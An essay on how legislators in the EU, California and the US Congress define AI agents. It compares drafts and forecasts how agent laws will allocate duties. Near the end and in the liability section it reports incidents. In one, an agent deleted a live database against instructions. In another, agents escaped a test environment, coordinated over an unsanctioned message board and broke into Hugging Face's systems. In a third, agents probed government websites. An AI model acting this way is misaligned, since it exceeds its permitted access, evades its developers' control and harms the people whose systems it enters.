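*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven laws, guidelines and other frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, acknowledges that no formal legal definition exists.

The EU's AI Act does not define "AI agent" either, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) considers the omission deliberate. The Act regulates AI systems by what they do so that lawmakers need not rewrite it for each new design. Agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system, and the duties that apply depend on what the agent is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while mainly transparency duties apply to one that answers customers and issues refunds, unless it feeds into decisions on credit or insurance. If a company builds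 an agent on another developer's model, that developer has duties for the model and the company has duties for the agent.

This approach gives companies no definition of "agent" to lobby over, but it also gives them little certainty. The EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026.

California came closest to enacting a definition. Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1106 began as a bill about data brokers, and the Senate passed that version 39 to 0 on May 19, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026). On June 11, Cabaldon replaced the bill's contents with a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence", so the Senate vote does not show whether senators support the definition.

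The new text directed a state office to consider agents when it analyses threats to infrastructure, and a later amendment added agents to the state's inventory of its own AI systems. The new text put no duties on companies, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026) treated the wording as important because California's definition of "artificial intelligence" had spread to 13 sections of its codes within 18 months of taking effect. The committee had four drafts to compare.

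| Draft | Main test | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bill of June 11 | "stochastic" AI that can plan multistep tasks, act with tools, and reach beyond its own network or shell | a capable system that cannot leave its own network falls outside |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group | "multiple coordinated AI agents" that meet any one of three tests | an agent that works alone falls outside |
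| Committee staff | "one or more agents" that can split up tasks, adapt, and "select, direct, or execute actions" | "agents" has no definition |
| Bill of July 2 | AI that splits up goals and adjusts "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and can act in the world | a system that waits for consent may fall outside |

"Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the output, as it does in today's language models. CAIDP objected that the word would exempt equally dangerous agents of other designs, and that the June text required all three abilities at once. The committee's staff called that text "neither simple nor broad". Cabaldon supplied the July version himself, but its list of ways to act ends with "or operating outside its own", with the noun missing.

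The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 0. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) then lists it as "Hold in committee" on August 13 without giving a reason, and the definition did not advance.

A second Cabaldon bill, SB 1159, did become law. It provides that "autonomous agents" are not persons under California's public-records and open-meetings laws, so an agent cannot file records requests in its own right. A person may use one to help, as long as the volume is consistent with ordinary participation (GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026)). The law does not define "autonomous agents", but this matters little because it excludes all AI systems anyway.

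U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. His office's one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), describes an agent as a system that perceives its environment, can act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules", and makes decisions with minimal human oversight in pursuit of a goal. Read literally, this description is broad enough to include a thermostat.

The bill itself relies on a narrower term, "custodial user agent". The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, defines this as a software-based agent that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform. The authorisation must be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Those platforms would have to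 give such agents access on the same terms as their users.

### Four agents and five choices

Four invented products show what depends on the wording:

- A shopping assistant searches websites and fills a basket, but asks its user before it pays.
- A coding agent works alone through a list of software repairs overnight.
- A shop's support bot answers customers and can issue refunds.
- A team of agents prepares 400 supplier payments a day, and a manager approves them all with one click.

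| Product | SB 1106, June | CAIDP's draft | SB 1106, July | Warner's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping assistant | inside | outside if it works alone | probably inside | inside on a large platform |
| Coding agent | inside only if it can leave its own network or shell | outside | inside | normally outside |
| Support bot | probably outside | outside if it works alone | inside only if it plans its own steps | outside, because it acts for the shop |
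| Team of agents | inside only if it can leave its own network or shell | inside | probably inside | normally outside |

All four are AI systems under the EU's Act.

Autonomy is the drafter's hardest choice. Blycha and colleagues define an agent as any system that selects and takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". Whether a system fits this definition depends on what counts as an action and what counts as approval. The shopping assistant isn't an agent if its only action is the payment, which a human approves, but it is one if every search and click counts. The manager has formally approved every payment, but if she spends ten minutes on the batch, each payment gets a second and a half of her attention. SB 53's requirement of "no meaningful human oversight" raises the same problem for cyberattacks.

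Osmond and Jego would avoid such disputes by dropping degrees of autonomy. They argue that a program is an agent when it runs in a loop, acting, observing the result and acting again, and that one model with tools is enough for this. The test is easier to apply because an engineer can check whether the loop exists. But it treats an assistant that asks before paying the same as one that doesn't, although the first is much safer for its user. A law could define agents by the loop and reduce the duties for those that ask for human approval.

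Drafters also have to decide whether a system that only advises counts as an agent. The committee staff's phrase "select, direct, or execute actions" covers software that chooses a supplier and leaves a person to pay. If the phrase used "and" instead of "or", it would not cover that software. Including advice would cover many ordinary assistants, but excluding it would let a company avoid the law by having a person carry out the final step.

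Another question is who is responsible for what an agent does. Existing law sometimes gives a clear answer for the support bot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Responsibility is harder to assign for the coding agent. In 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. The tool's maker, the developer of the underlying model and the customer who gave the agent access might each blame one of the others.

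Warner's draft places its duties on the agent, which must protect the user's data, avoid foreseeable harm and not benefit at the user's expense. This would forbid the $450 purchase. But software can't pay a fine, so the provider has to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply. An agent's violations count against the provider only if they form a pattern. A provider is whoever "operates or offers" the agent, including a person who runs one for herself, so a hobbyist would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before her own agent could use a platform's new interface.

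The bill does not settle who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The loss could fall on her, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider.

Both versions of SB 1106 exclude a system that only responds to direct prompts and cannot reach a network or a shell. A chatbot that searches the web meets at most one of these conditions, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, and its developer would have to argue that it doesn't meet the main definition.

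Finally, somebody has to keep the text current. The committee's staff advised starting broad, because it is easier to narrow a definition for one law than to widen it after other laws have copied it. Warner's draft gives the FTC wide powers to write rules and set terms for particular kinds of commerce, but fixes the definition and the 50 million figure in the statute.

### What companies have asked for

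No company or trade association registered a position on SB 1106. The only group on file was CAIDP, which would have supported the bill with a different definition. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Salesforce and Google all sell tools for building agents, as the committee noted, and a definition that other laws might copy should interest them. Their silence is weak evidence that they accepted the wording, because the bill cost them nothing, it ended only nine weeks after its first agent text, and any messages to Cabaldon's office would be private.

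Companies have been more open about liability. In its registration statement, Anthropic warns that it may face claims over an agent's actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". The warning is meant for investors, not lawmakers, but it suggests which wording the company would welcome. The Emerging Payments Association Asia, whose working group on agents includes the bank HSBC as a founding member, has complained that the region has no agreed standard on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions.

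Some banks have responded by blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. Jeff McMillan, a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, explained that "there are no agreed standards yet for how a bank verifies an agent".

Blocking would be harder under Warner's bill, which covers personal finance as well as shops and social media. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the bill's access rules as essentially portability and interoperability requirements. Independent agent makers would gain access to their larger competitors' customers, and platforms could no longer favour their own agents. AI services also count as platforms, so a chatbot company with more than 50 million American customers would have to admit other companies' agents while demanding that other platforms admit its own. An association that represents platforms, banks and agent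 start-ups would struggle to agree on the bill.

Its members could more easily agree on a role for human approval. In Colorado, CCIA sought a presumption for general-purpose tools under a person's full authority. That presumption would suit most companies that sell agents, but it concerned automated decisions. There is little evidence of what companies want from a definition of agents, so any forecast has to rely on what the same associations sought in earlier disputes.

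### Five forecasts

These forecasts cover US state and federal laws enacted by the end of 2028 that impose duties on companies regarding AI agents. The percentages are based on judgment rather than calculation.

| Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval will take a system outside the definition or its main duties | 70% | most of the statutes fully cover a system that waits for approval before each payment, deletion or message |
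| Companies will have to report some agent incidents that injure nobody and damage nothing | 70% | the reporting duties mostly require injury or damage first |
| Chatbots that cannot act will be outside, and general assistants that can act will be inside | 75% | most of the statutes exempt general assistants that can act |
| The company that deploys an agent will have heavier duties than the developer of its model | 55% | most of the statutes put equal or heavier duties on the model's developer |
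| Agencies will be able to clarify the definition but not widen it | 65% | most of the statutes let an agency bring in new kinds of agent by regulation |

Human approval is a likely way to fall outside a legal definition of an agent, because most descriptions of an agent already mention the lack of it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and California's rules on automated decisions both depend on how much a person does, and the July text of SB 1106 included a clause on waiting for consent. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, which bars employers from leaving discipline and firing decisions to AI alone (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

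The main counterexample is Illinois, where employers must give notice even when software only influences a hiring decision. Warner's draft also covers the shopping assistant, no matter how often it asks permission. No state enacted "controlling factor", Workday's phrase for the narrowest test. Drafters will probably require human approval to be "meaningful", and companies will then lobby over whether a manager's single click qualifies.

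The second forecast goes against the pattern set by SB 53 and its copies, which mostly require a report only after somebody is hurt. Agents make this gap more obvious, since they can break into a computer system without hurting anyone. Wiener has since called the gap a mistake, and the FRONTIER Act would close much of it. The forecast remains uncertain because Congress has not passed that bill, and Warner's Secure AI Development Act, a companion to the AI AGENT Act, would make incident reporting voluntary.

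Companies have usually won exclusions for narrow products but not for general ones, as happened with companion chatbots in California. SB 1106 would have excluded systems that only answer prompts, which legislators could easily accept because such systems aren't agents in any ordinary sense. An exemption for a general assistant that can spend money would be much harder to defend. The best precedent for one is Colorado's law on automated decisions, which excludes general chatbots if the developer's usage policy forbids such decisions. Agent developers could ask for the same treatment.

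The forecast about deployers is barely better than even. Colorado's new law and the EU's code of practice both leave much of the responsibility to companies that use a model or build on it, and Warner's draft regulates whoever operates or offers the agent. Against this, several recent proposals reach the developer:

- A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
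- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
- New Jersey's A5607 would make providers of chatbots liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, traces it to a model bill from the privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups, so companies are not the only ones who supply legislators with drafts.

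None of the three has passed. If the Hawley–Murphy bill did, it would be strong evidence against the forecast.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are models for a weak power to update definitions, and SB 1106 gave nobody the power to revise its definition. But New York's chatbot law and the EU's AI Act both let officials extend the rules. A legislature that doubts it can keep up with agents might copy either of them.

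### Why the earlier record may mislead

The companies negotiated most of the earlier definitions before agents had done much visible damage. On July 16, 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model had reached other people's systems during a test, and OpenAI reported that its agents had probed American and Australian government websites.

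These incidents fit badly with definitions written for products. Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he introduced his bill, but a custodial user agent needs a user's express authorisation, which the escaped agents lacked. The 50 million threshold and the duty to protect the user's data would not have mattered either. A law that covers only agents on the market, or that puts the main duties on deployers, misses an agent that escapes from its developer's own laboratory. Legislators who have these cases in mind may write a broader definition than any in the texts so far. On November 16, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attacks under existing law, without waiting for a definition.

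The politics have also changed, though not in one direction. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" early in September, then on September 29 signed an accord with the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two safety bills through the Senate that month. The White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If the White House prevails, courts may define an agent before Congress does.

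Companies may also find it harder to lobby together over rules for agents. A count of training operations applies to every large model in much the same way, so developers could object to it jointly. Agents differ more, and a bank, an online shop and a start-up whose agent uses the bank's card to buy from the shop want different things from a rule on access or liability. Earlier research on trade lobbying suggests that companies with distinctive products tend to lobby alone.

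The developers may move closer together on safety while competing over products. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Four subscribers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit gives developers a reason to seek any shared limits on agents from a legislature, because antitrust law protects joint requests made there. Companies that want a legal limit may ask for a broader definition of "AI agent" than their associations have sought so far.
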